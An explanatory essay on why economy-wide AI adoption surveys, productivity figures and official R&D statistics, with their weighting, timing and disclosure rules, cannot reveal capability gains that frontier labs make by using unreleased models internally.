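# Why economy-wide adoption statistics cannot detect capability gains inside frontier AI labs

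## What is the difference between AI adoption and AI capability?

AI capability is what an AI system can do, regardless of who has access to it. AI adoption is the decision by a person, team or firm to use one. Researchers measure capability by giving a system tasks and scoring the results. Statistical offices and market researchers measure adoption by asking people whether they use AI or by counting customers. They often report an adoption rate, the share of firms or people that use AI in a given period. Diffusion, the wider process behind that rate, is the spread of a technology's use through firms, workers and households.

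Capability and adoption can diverge most easily at frontier labs, the few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general AI models. Their staff use new models before customers can. A lab could become much faster at AI research with a model that nobody outside the lab has used, and business surveys, national accounts, productivity figures and user counts might hardly change. Whether they would change depends on what each one measures and when.

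### From a research result to output per hour

A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, gives an example of how an AI technology spreads. A company creates the next version of a large language model, someone uses it to build a better legal research tool, and law firms adopt the tool. The example leaves out that the company that trains the model can use it before anyone else, and that a law firm can buy a tool long before its lawyers get more done in an hour.

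The advance begins when researchers at the lab find, say, a training method that makes a model better at following an argument across thousands of pages, and the model scores higher on the lab's tests. Next comes internal deployment, a developer's use of a model in its own work. The lab's engineers can use the model on their code and experiment logs while it is still unreleased, meaning that the public and ordinary customers cannot use it. On release, the lab sells access to the model, and a software firm builds the legal research tool. Adoption by others follows as law firms buy the tool and lawyers learn which questions to trust it with. Output per hour changes last, if at all, because law firms first have to rearrange their work so that the same lawyers finish more cases.

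| Kind of record | Stage at which the advance can first change it |
|---|---|
| The lab's own test scores | Research result |
| The lab's logs of AI use and computing time | Internal deployment |
| Public benchmark results; counts of users, subscriptions and tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) | Release |
| Surveys of businesses and households | Adoption by others |
| Productivity statistics | Output per hour |

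National accounts, the system behind gross domestic product, include the lab's spending on staff and computers from the start, but they record it the same way whether the training method worked or failed. Sales that the method made possible appear only after release. In surveys, a law firm that already reports using AI will still answer yes after it switches to a much better model, so the adoption rate does not change.

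*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes rules under which companies must disclose little about their internal development and use of AI, and most obligations begin when they release a system externally. Governments and the public therefore see little of this internal activity.

At that stage, a lab is both the producer and the first user of its systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal deployment, predicted that companies would deploy the most advanced future systems internally first. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) write in *When AI Builds AI* that this is already common practice for existing models. Their report covers a July 2025 workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held with people from labs, government, academia and civil society. They give two reasons why labs are well placed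 to benefit from their own models. Staff know what a model does well and badly, so they can choose tasks that suit it. They also know AI research best, so they develop and test new models with that work in mind. One lab employee at the workshop described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand new environments for training future models, far more than the employee could have made alone. A lab's engineers can also build their own products around a model instead of waiting for somebody else to do it, as a law firm must.

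These anecdotes from a closed meeting show that labs use their models early and heavily. It is harder to say how much they gain from this. Toner and colleagues also cite a study in which AI tools slowed some software developers down. Part of the difficulty is that people measure the gain in several different ways.

### Automation, uplift and acceleration

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of building and improving AI systems. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide it into finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI R&D automation means that AI systems do parts of this work that people used to do. Toner and colleagues define the term more loosely, as any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI R&D. By this definition, automation always speeds up progress. Whether it does should be left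 open, because a lab can hand a great deal of work to AI without improving its models any faster if that work wasn't what limited progress.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that Toner and colleagues apply to AI research, gives the arithmetic. Suppose AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest as it was. The whole then goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

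If AI does half the work ten times faster, the work as a whole speeds up by a factor of about 1.8. That factor cannot exceed 2, however fast AI becomes at its half. This calculation assumes a fixed list of tasks, so its estimate may be too low if AI learns to do the remaining half, or too high if further progress turns out to need new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do.

Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI increases what a researcher gets done, but its size depends on whether one measures speed or value. In a survey of AI use, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) distinguished the two, defining value as what a respondent, their team or their leadership would find valuable. A researcher might use AI to make twenty charts in an hour that would otherwise take days, but the gain in value is smaller than the time saved suggests, because nobody would have spent days on those charts. METR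 therefore expects measures of speed to overstate the gain, though it acknowledges that value is harder for respondents to think about.

AI R&D acceleration is the factor by which AI progress at a lab has sped up compared with an earlier period, whatever the cause, including more computing power, more staff or a lucky discovery. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) separates this acceleration from AI's share of it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and that METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. Estimates of the pace range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one, depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic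 redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Substantial acceleration could also come before full automation. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument overlooked this possibility.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a widely discussed paper published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI changes society only when people put it to use. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, which does not mean unimportant. They separate invention (new methods, such as large language models), innovation (products and applications that people can use) and adoption, which adds up to diffusion. Each has its own speed limits, so they expect the economic transformation to take decades,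 even if the methods improve very quickly.

Much of their case is historical. Electric dynamos had little effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because the large gains came only when factory owners redesigned whole buildings around the production line. In a more recent example from medicine, a tool for predicting sepsis seemed highly accurate in its developer's validation but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, which cannot help a physician who has not yet noticed the infection.

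Adoption figures are evidence in this argument because they test its central step, from availability to use. If capability were the only thing holding AI back, people would use a capable system heavily as soon as they could get it. Narayanan and Kapoor point to a finding that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Assuming a gain of about 25% for each hour of use, this implied a rise in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), gives a stronger example. Almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT users access to "thinking" models, which work through a problem before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

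Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* uses the same kind of data, including user numbers, business payments, token volumes and surveys up to mid-2025, but concludes that AI has spread faster than almost any earlier technology. The disagreement is partly about what to count. Epoch AI's comparison with older technologies relies mainly on how many people use AI, while Narayanan and Kapoor stress how long people use it and what for. Both sides are arguing about diffusion, and either could be right whether capabilities inside the labs are improving quickly or slowly.

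The more recent *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, from the newsletter How to Think About Technology (2026), finds people taking up generative AI so normally that it is "boring even". That may be a fair description of users, but it too contains no information about models that have not been released to them.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves do not infer slow progress in the labs from slow adoption. In their guide, they expect gradual impacts "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". They also concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems in a repeating loop. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) likewise defends the framework "unless and until" some such discontinuity arrives. By November 2026 the two were treating recursive self-improvement as a research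 problem of its own. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) list progress towards it separately from the pace of diffusion, and they propose to study it by giving AI agents open-ended research to do. In their first trials, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

Their framework still omits the labs' own use of AI. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, match methods with benchmarks, products with studies of how much they help users, early adoption with surveys, and the later adaptation of organisations with economic indicators. None of these four metrics captures a lab's use of an unreleased model to build the next one, because the lab has gone from method to use without selling a product or joining the population of ordinary adopters.

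### What slow adoption can tell an observer

The claim depends on two premises. The first is that economy-wide statistics measure the spread of AI or the effects of that spread. The second is that capability gains, including those a lab uses in its own research, can occur before they spread. If both are true, a flat or slowly rising adoption rate is weak evidence about whether such gains are occurring.

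An observation favours one hypothesis over another only to the extent that it is more likely under the first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adoption has a 95% chance of staying flat this year if no lab has made a large internal gain, and a 90% chance if one has. Seeing flat adoption then multiplies the odds against a gain by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which barely changes them. A surge in adoption would also be weak evidence of a gain, since a price cut or a better app can bring in millions of users without any change at the frontier.

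The second premise is only that capability gains can come before adoption, which requires no dramatic scenario. How long adoption statistics miss those gains depends on how soon a lab releases its models and how widely they are used. If a lab releases its models within weeks and customers switch at once, token counts will soon reflect the new model. Epoch AI found that nearly all paid use of Anthropic's models through one marketplace moved to the latest version within two months. But a released model may not be widely used. Toner and colleagues note that labs have plenty of data on their own research and much less on other industries, so a lab might completely automate its research and still struggle to make the resulting systems useful elsewhere. Adoption could then stay slow for years while the lab made fast progress internally. The workshop's participants disagreed widely about how likely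 such outcomes are.

The first premise has to be checked separately for each statistic, because a statistic can miss a gain inside a lab in four ways. First, the gain may be out of scope, as when a count of paying subscribers leaves out employees who use an unreleased model. Second, it may have too little weight. In a survey that counts each of a million firms equally, five labs make up 0.0005% of the total, so no change in their answers could noticeably move the result. Third, statisticians may value the gain wrongly. If they record a model at what it cost to build, two models with the same cost look identical even when one is twice as useful for research. Fourth, they may record the gain late, after the lab has turned it into a product and customers have paid for it. The same figure can have more than one of these faults, and each needs a different remedy. Waiting helps only if the statistic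 will eventually record the gain. If the gain has too little weight, statisticians need to report the labs separately. If it is valued wrongly, they need to measure performance as well as cost. If it is out of scope, somebody needs to collect new data.

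## Why does a survey of businesses not register what AI developers do?

The main source of figures on AI adoption by US firms is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the US Census Bureau conducts every two weeks. In the latest results, for the two weeks to 1 November 2026, 25.0% of employers said they had used AI. Most frontier labs are US employers, and few firms use AI more heavily. But the labs' use has almost no effect on that percentage because of how the Bureau calculates it.

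### From 1.2 million firms to one percentage

According to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the Bureau draws about 1.2 million businesses each year from its register of employers, leaving out farms, railroads, government bodies and a few other groups. It takes the same percentage of businesses from each sector and state, so a company with 10,000 employees has no better chance of selection than a bakery with four. The Bureau then splits the sample into six panels of about 200,000 and contacts one panel every two weeks, so each business gets the questionnaire every twelve weeks for a year.

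Answering is voluntary, and about nine in ten businesses don't. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board note (Allen, 2026), reports about 20,000 replies per round in late 2025. The Bureau gives extra weight to replies from groups of firms that answer less often. It defines these groups by state, sector and size, and the top size class starts at 20 employees, so an AI lab with several thousand staff is in the same size class as a restaurant with 25.

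The published rate is

(sum of the weights of firms that answered yes) / (sum of the weights of all firms that answered the question)

The survey weights each reply by the number of firms it represents. The United States has roughly six million employer firms, so if 20,000 reply, each reply represents about 300 firms. The formula does not include how many people a firm employs, what it spends on AI or how good that AI is. Firms that answer "do not know", about 10% to 11% of respondents in late 2025, stay in the denominator, so they lower the rate as much as firms that answer "no".

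### How the wording moved the rate

From September 2023 the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% said yes at first and about 10% by late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau replaced that phrase with "in any of its business functions", and 17.3% said yes in the first survey with the new wording.

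Little of that jump can be real growth in AI use. The Bureau lost three rounds of data to a government shutdown, so several weeks passed between the last answers to the old question and the first answers to the new one. But the rate had risen by only 3.9 percentage points in the year to September 2025, a pace that would add about half a point in six weeks. Many firms that used AI for advertising or bookkeeping had correctly answered "no" to the old question as it was worded.

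European data support this explanation. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, coordinates a survey across 32 countries that asks firms with at least ten employees whether they use any of eight listed AI technologies for any business purpose. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that about 21% of the EU firms that use AI use it in production, against 35% in marketing and sales. On average, five times as many European firms use AI for any purpose as use it in production. Applying the European pattern to the US rate of early 2025, about 7%, gives an estimate of 34% for any purpose. The Bureau's new question produced half that. The St. Louis Fed's economists suspect that the format explains part of the remaining difference, since firms may recall uses when shown a list of specific technologies that they would not recall when asked about AI in general.

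The European list would not help much in detecting capability gains inside frontier labs. A lab could tick most of the eight boxes in its first year, and it would tick the same ones once its models were doing half of its research.

The Bureau has since changed the wording again, to comply with an executive order. Willison (2026) noticed in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that since 19 October 2026 the questionnaire has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, Kent Applied's tabulation of the Bureau's results, gives a rate of 24.6% in the last survey with the old term, and 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two, so the new term seems to have made little difference. From November 2025 to early October 2026, while the wording stayed the same, the rate rose by 7.3 points, about as much as the earlier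 change in wording had added all at once.

Reading the series as a measure of AI progress can lead to serious errors. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart titled "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies", which showed the rate among firms with 250 or more employees slipping from about 14% to 12% over the summer. When Willison updated the chart a year later, the rate for these firms on the broader question had climbed from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. The two series are not comparable, but the newer one shows no such decline.

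### Why 18%, 41% and 78% can all be right

At the end of 2025, three US surveys gave three very different adoption rates, which Allen set side by side.

| Survey | Who answers | What the rate is a share of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | About 20,000 businesses per round | Firms | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | 5,000 to 6,000 individuals per quarter | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
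| Survey of Business Uncertainty | 1,032 executives | Workers whose employer uses AI | 78% |

The Real-Time Population Survey is a household survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta runs the Survey of Business Uncertainty. Its 78% figure weights firms by employment, so a firm with 1,000 employees counts a hundred times as much as one with ten.

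The measured adoption rate can depend heavily on the unit counted. In a hypothetical economy, nine firms have 10 employees each and one has 260, for a total of 350 workers. The large firm and one of the small ones use AI. The share of firms using AI is 2 out of 10, or 20%. Weighted by employment, the rate is 270 out of 350, or 77%, because it counts everyone at an adopting firm, including people who never use AI. If all ten employees of the small firm and half of those at the large firm use AI, the share of workers using it is 140 out of 350, or 40%.

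The real economy is about as lopsided. Firms with fewer than 50 employees are 95% of all US firms but have 27% of the jobs, while firms with 250 or more are 0.9% of firms and have 56% of the jobs. Large firms also use AI more. Allen therefore thinks the most important reason for the differences is the unit of analysis and the make-up of the samples.

Weighting by employment may explain only part of the gap between the Census Bureau's adoption rate and the Atlanta Fed's. When Census Bureau statisticians weighted their own survey this way for the winter of 2025–26, the rate rose from 18% to 32%, which closes 14 points of the 60-point gap. The remaining 46 points must come from other differences, several of which Allen also lists. The executives the Atlanta Fed surveys choose from seven categories of technology, including robotics and data processing with machine learning. They may also know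 more about their firms than the people who answer the Census Bureau's emailed survey, and they may feel some pressure to report that they are keeping up.

### Three labs among six million firms

If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had never used AI and all three started in the same fortnight, the true firm-weighted rate would rise by 3 firms out of 6 million, or 0.00005 percentage points. The Bureau publishes the rate to one decimal place, which is too coarse to measure a change that small.

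The survey probably wouldn't include the labs' answers. About one in five employers is in the sample in a given year, one in six sampled firms gets the questionnaire in a given round, and about one in ten of those firms replies. If the labs reply as often as other firms, the chance that a particular lab's reply enters a particular round is about 1 in 300. If all three labs did reply in the same round, each reply would be weighted to represent about 300 firms, and together they would move the adoption rate by about 0.015 percentage points. For a rate near 25%, the margin of error from sampling alone is at least half a percentage point either way.

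Weighting by employment gives the labs slightly more effect on the survey result, mostly because Google DeepMind is counted with the rest of Alphabet, Google's parent company. In its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* questionnaire (2025), the Census Bureau tells each company to give one answer for all its domestic operations, including subsidiaries. Alphabet's answer therefore covers DeepMind, except for staff in London, who are outside the survey. If Alphabet and the other two labs employ 170,000 people in the United States, out of about 135 million in the private sector, a switch from "no" to "yes" by all three would raise the employment-weighted rate by 0.13 percentage points. Nearly all of that increase would reflect Alphabet's advertising, sales and cloud staff.

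Results for a single sector are not much better at registering AI developers. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* reports that 39.7% of firms in the Information sector, which includes software publishers, used AI in May 2026. That was twice the national rate, but the sector also includes other publishers, broadcasters and film companies. The Bureau also leaves firms that operate in more than one sector out of the sector totals, which probably excludes Alphabet.

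### A firm can only start using AI once

These calculations overstate what the survey can detect, because AI developers' switch from "no" to "yes" has already happened. A company that sells access to a language model was already using AI to produce a service when the Bureau first asked in September 2023, so any truthful answer it has given since then has been "yes".

In the formula for the adoption rate, a lab contributes its weight multiplied by 1. The 1 would not change if its engineers went from using a model to complete lines of code in 2023 to leaving whole experiments to it now. Giving labs more weight would not reveal that change either. If the Bureau surveyed only the three labs, adoption would have been 100% in 2023 and would be 100% today.

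Other firms are also approaching the ceiling on measured adoption. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI and 75% of executives expected their firms to use it within three years. *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026) reports that in a later round, which added Canada, Mexico and South Africa, a net 4% of firms expected to go from using no AI to using some. If those forecasts are right, adoption in such surveys will level off over the next few years, however quickly AI improves and however much more of it firms use.

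### What the AI supplement adds

The Census Bureau knows that a single question misses a lot. Between November 2025 and February 2026 it added a long set of questions on AI to the survey. According to the change request for this supplement (Bonney 2025, *BTOS AI Supplement Nonsub*), the Bureau wanted to cover functions beyond production and find out what employees do with AI. About 117,000 businesses replied, roughly 10% of those asked.

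*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed the survey answers and found that 57% of firms using AI used it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions listed. Sales and marketing was the most common, at 52% of adopters, followed by strategy and business development at 45% and IT at 41%. Employees used AI in their own tasks at 23% of all firms, or 41% when firms are weighted by employment. Among firms whose employees used generative AI, 85% reported using it for writing or editing and 50% for finding information or technical help. Some firms reported that employees used AI but that no business function did, and others reported the reverse.

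One of the 15 functions is research and development, so the survey has already asked whether businesses used AI for R&D in the last six months. The possible answers are "yes", "no" and "don't know". For a pharmaceutical company or a carmaker, a change from "no" to "yes" would be informative. A frontier lab would have answered "yes" from the start, so this question, like the general one, cannot detect further gains there.

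A follow-up question comes closer to measuring AI R&D automation. Firms that report using AI for a task "previously done by an employee" say whether AI took over a small, moderate or large number of tasks. Bonney and colleagues found that 71% of these firms chose "small". Because the scale has only three levels, a lab could move up it twice at most. The questionnaire doesn't define a task or a large number, and it covers the whole company, so a lab could reach the top level by automating customer support. The count also wouldn't include work that no employee had done before, such as generating thousands of training environments, which the questionnaire treats as a new task.

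The supplement also asks whether AI changed the firm's total employment. Tabarrok reports that 2.3% of firms said AI had increased employment, 2.0% said AI had decreased it, and 95.7% said AI had made no difference. In every sector except information, at least 92% of firms reported no change. A lab's answer to this question could at least vary, but it would be hard to interpret. A lab whose models do more of the research might hire fewer engineers, or it might hire more because each is more productive.

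The AI supplement is also infrequent, and its results arrive late. The Bureau had run only one before the latest, in the winter of 2023–24, and it published the latest results in April 2026, more than two months after collection ended. Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026) describes the Bureau's September 2026 proposal to repeat the supplement and move questions on generative AI and employment into the regular survey. The Bureau is also considering publishing supplement data more than once a year, which would shorten the delay but would not change what a lab could answer.

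### Would questions about intensity solve it?

A survey designer could object that the problem described so far comes from asking yes-or-no questions. If a survey instead asks how many hours people use AI, how much the firm spends on it or how many tasks AI does, an early adopter's answers can keep rising.

Some surveys already measure how much people and businesses use AI. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), from the British government's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, reports a telephone survey of 3,503 businesses in early 2026. It covers the share of staff who use AI, how often they use it and what the business spends on it, and devotes a chapter to "intensive adopters". In the United States, the Real-Time Population Survey found that 41% of workers used generative AI for their job in November 2025, but only 12% had used it daily in the previous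 week. Yotzov and colleagues found that the executives in their survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. These are much better measures of diffusion than an adoption rate, and they remove its ceiling.

The labs employ so few people that even a large change in how they work barely moves an average per worker. Suppose 20,000 people at the three labs go from 10 hours of AI use a week to 40. That adds 600,000 hours a week, which raises the average across 135 million workers by 16 seconds.

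Hours of use are also a poor measure of automation, even inside a lab. A researcher who discusses code with a model all afternoon reports several hours of use. If the researcher later spends ten minutes giving instructions to AI agents that work through the night, the reported hours fall while AI does a larger share of the work. Counting tools has a similar weakness. The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption* reports Office for National Statistics figures showing that the share of UK firms with at least ten employees using AI rose from 12% to 35% between 2023 and 2026, while the average adopter used 1.6 AI tools. A lab that replaced its internal model with a far better one would not raise that average, because it would still be using one tool.

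Questions about spending are the most promising, because a frontier lab has few employees but spends a very large amount on computing, so a few developers could make up a visible share of national AI spending. The Annual Integrated Economic Survey is another Census Bureau survey of businesses. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* recommends adding a question about AI spending and keeping the question about software spending that the Bureau planned to drop.

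A survey question about AI spending would suit a law firm, which receives an invoice for its AI. A lab pays for chips, electricity and staff rather than buying its own unreleased model, and the same chips may train a new model, serve customers and run agents for the lab's researchers. Its accountants would have to separate these uses to report the cost of AI-assisted research. Even then, that cost would not rise just because the model improved, and it would fall if the lab found a cheaper way to run it.

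Questions about how intensively firms use AI could still reveal something if the Census Bureau put them to specific labs. It could ask, for instance, how much of their computing power AI agents used for research and how many experiments ran without a person in charge. Each lab's answers would have to be tracked separately over time, since averaging them with other firms' answers would hide the changes again. The Bureau could collect this information but could not publish it in a form that identified the lab, a restriction that also affects official R&D statistics.

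## Can official R&D statistics show the spending of a few large AI companies?

The US government already requires large companies to report their research spending each year in the Business Enterprise Research and Development (BERD) Survey, which the Census Bureau runs with the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), part of the National Science Foundation. The survey adds up dollars instead of counting firms, so a few labs with very large budgets can move its totals. But the Bureau is not allowed to reveal what any one company reported, and it publishes the totals almost two years after the spending.

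### Who has to answer

The survey covers for-profit companies with at least ten US employees, except in farming and a few other industries. According to NCSES, about 1.16 million companies qualify, and the Census Bureau sampled 46,000 of them for 2023. The sample includes every company known to be a very large R&D performer, and those with the largest payrolls. Each of these companies represents only itself in the results, while a small firm picked at random can represent up to 250 firms.

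The law requires companies to respond, but only 71% did so for 2023. Big spenders were more likely to respond. Among companies with a record of doing research, those that responded accounted for 94% of the R&D that the Bureau expected to cover. If a large company leaves a question blank, analysts can fill it in from the company's website, annual report or government records, though they have fewer sources if the company publishes no accounts.

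Suppose a lab raises its US research spending from $5 billion to $15 billion. NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion* gives total US business R&D for 2023. The extra $10 billion would raise that total by 1.4%, about five times the survey's standard error from sampling. By contrast, all three labs together could not change the published rate in the Census Bureau's adoption survey.

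### What counts as AI research

Companies report how much of their domestic R&D concerns AI. NCSES added questions on AI to the 2018 questionnaire, and the series that economists use starts in 2019. The latest detailed figures, in NCSES's *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey aggregate estimates, by questionnaire reference*, are for 2023. Companies spent $64.8 billion on AI R&D that year, $62.4 billion of it their own money and $2.4 billion from customers and other outside funders. The total for 2022 was $37.0 billion, according to NCSES's *U.S. business R&D performed, by industry and select technology focus* (2025), so spending apparently rose by 75% in a year. A study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that AI's share of corporate R&D tripled from about 3% in 2019 to 9% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *US businesses fund larger share of corporate research spending*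 (2026).

The rise is probably real, but its size is uncertain. NCSES flags the AI figures for both years because more than half of each comes from filling in missing answers and reweighting the rest. Companies also decide what counts as AI, and the survey's definition is broad. It includes speech recognition, machine vision and software that recommends products or forecasts sales, so a retailer's demand forecasting goes into the same total as the training of a frontier model.

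The question is about research on AI, regardless of who or what does the work. A drug company that uses AI to find new molecules is doing research on drugs. Nearly all research at a frontier lab is on AI, so the AI share of its R&D stays close to 100% whether people or AI agents run the experiments.

The statistics also arrive late. NCSES scheduled its next release for 29 October 2026, nearly 22 months after the end of 2024, the year it covers. SSTI's *Useful Stats* gives the new total, $765 billion, but in mid-November the St. Louis Fed's economists were still using 2023 as their latest year. A lab could train several generations of models in 22 months and use each to help build the next.

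Companies also report how much they expect to spend the following year, which could in principle shorten the wait for data. In the 2023 survey, they forecast $815 billion of domestic R&D for 2024, about $50 billion more than the total later published. The published forecasts do not separate AI from other research.

### Which industry does a lab belong to?

NCSES sorts companies by industry to show where research takes place, using the North American Industry Classification System (NAICS). AI labs don't have their own code. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025), a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, looks for AI production in several industries, including software publishing (code 5132), computer systems design (5415) and scientific research and development (541715), where the 2022 edition of NAICS lists AI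 research as an example.

A lab could plausibly fit any of the three, because it sells software subscriptions, may build systems for large customers, and employs many researchers. The BERD Survey assigns a company the code of the business in which it did the most domestic R&D that year. Two similar labs could still be classified in different industries if their accountants described the same work differently.

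The rule can distort industry figures when a lab belongs to a larger company. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) lists SpaceX/xAI among the handful of labs that dominate model development in the United States. Suppose, with invented figures, that SpaceX spends $5 billion on rocket research and $4 billion on AI. All $9 billion would count as research by an aerospace manufacturer. If AI spending then rose to $6 billion, the whole company could be reclassified as a software publisher. Aerospace research would appear to fall by $9 billion and software research to rise by $11 billion, although the company had only increased its AI spending by $2 billion.

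NCSES has two ways to limit this problem. It asks companies to divide their R&D among lines of business, and it allows some companies with decentralised records to send a separate form for each operating unit and tabulates those forms separately. Alphabet could in principle report Google DeepMind this way, but whether it does is not public. DeepMind's work in London would in any case count as Alphabet's foreign R&D. The survey's published figures divide foreign R&D into research and development but give no amount for AI.

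### How two labs can hide a whole industry

Title 13 of the US Code allows the Census Bureau to use companies' answers only for statistics and forbids it to publish anything that would identify a company's data. Leaving out company names is not enough, because if only two labs did research in an industry, each could subtract its own spending from the published total to find the other's.

Statistical agencies commonly use the p-percent rule to decide which totals, or cells, in a table are too revealing. Let *T* be the total for the cell, *a* the largest company's spending and *b* the second largest company's. The agency withholds the total if

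*T* − *a* − *b* < (*p*/100) × *a*

The second-largest company can usually best estimate what the largest one spent. It can subtract its own spending, *b*, from the total, *T*, to find that the largest company spent at most *T* − *b*. That estimate is too high by *T* − *a* − *b*, the amount that all the other companies spent. The rule therefore blocks publication if the second-largest company could estimate the largest one's spending to within *p* per cent. An alternative, the dominance rule, blocks publication if the largest few companies account for more than a set share of the total, for example if the top two account for more than 85 per cent.

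Suppose lab A spends $12 billion on AI research, lab B spends $7 billion, and 30 smaller software publishers spend a total of $1 billion. The total is $20 billion, and the agency has set *p* at 10. Lab B could subtract its own $7 billion and conclude that lab A spent at most $13 billion, which is only 8% too high. The agency withholds the total because the smaller publishers' $1 billion is less than 10% of lab A's spending, which is $1.2 billion. The dominance rule gives the same result, because the two labs account for 95% of the spending.

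The agency must also stop readers from recovering the missing number by subtraction, so it withholds a second cell. In this invented table, that is the rest of the information sector:

| Industry | AI research ($ billion) | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Software publishing | 20 | Withheld |
| Data processing and hosting | 7 | 7 |
| Rest of the information sector | 5 | Withheld |
| Information sector | 32 | 32 |

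A reader can work out that the two withheld figures add up to $25 billion, but not how that total is split, so software publishers could have spent anything from nothing to $25 billion. Real tables contain ranges that are just as unhelpful. NCSES's *Domestic R&D paid for by the company* lists one year's spending by the soap, cleaning compounds and toilet preparations industry as "0 - 17,119", in millions of dollars. The industry spent about $2.5 billion the year before and $2.4 billion the year after.

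Instead of withholding the total, an agency can multiply each company's figure by a random factor before adding them up. If it multiplied lab A's spending by 1.1 and lab B's by 0.9, the published total would be $20.5 billion. Lab B would then overestimate lab A's spending by 12.5%, a large enough error to satisfy the rule. But if the agency drew new random factors each year, readers could not distinguish a real 10% rise at lab A from the noise.

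The national total for AI research is much safer to publish because so many companies contribute to it. Highfill and colleagues report that 2,590 companies spent money on AI R&D in 2019. The published total includes the labs' spending, but the public can't tell from it how much the labs spent.

### What the agency knows about a lab

The Census Bureau may have much more information about a lab than it can publish. A completed form shows the lab's research spending, how much of it went to AI, and the number of researchers, technicians and support staff. If the Bureau could publish those forms, outsiders would learn how quickly each lab was expanding its research, but not how productive that research was.

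Suppose lab A's models start to design and run half of its experiments, and the lab completes twice as many for the same $12 billion. The spending it reports on its form does not change. If the lab instead runs the original number of experiments for $8 billion, its reported R&D falls even though it has become more efficient. Spending could also rise to $20 billion because the lab paid more for chips or because several expensive training runs failed.

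Staff numbers are also hard to interpret, because AI agents are not employees. Their work enters the survey as a computing cost. The questionnaire divides R&D costs into twelve types, including salaries, materials and royalties, but has no separate line for computing. A lab that rents chips might enter the bill under leased equipment, purchased services or "all other costs". In 2023, "all other costs" came to $77.9 billion across all companies' self-funded domestic R&D.

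Accounting choices can also make identical research programmes look different. NCSES counts the purchase of long-lived equipment as capital expenditure and includes only its depreciation in R&D expense. A lab that buys $10 billion of chips and writes them off evenly over five years therefore reports $2 billion a year, while a lab that rents the same capacity reports the full rent. In the 2023 survey, some companies stopped counting spending that did not meet the official definition of R&D, which lowered the national total enough for NCSES to warn against comparisons with earlier years.

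### Could the survey reveal more?

Researchers can apply to use individual companies' forms in the Census Bureau's secure data centres. The Bureau judges each proposal on its scientific merit, feasibility, benefit to the Bureau and disclosure risk. This access is valuable for studying hundreds of companies, for example to find out whether firms that spend more on AI research later hire more scientists. It is much less useful for studying three labs, because researchers are not allowed to publish results that would reveal one company's answers.

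Broader cells would let the agency publish more of the totals. In the invented table, it could combine software publishing with data processing and hosting and publish a figure of $27 billion. The smaller companies would then account for $8 billion, enough to protect lab A under the p-percent rule, and the agency would no longer have to hide the rest of the sector. But a 10% increase at lab A would raise the combined figure by only 4.4%, and readers could not tell that the increase came from a lab.

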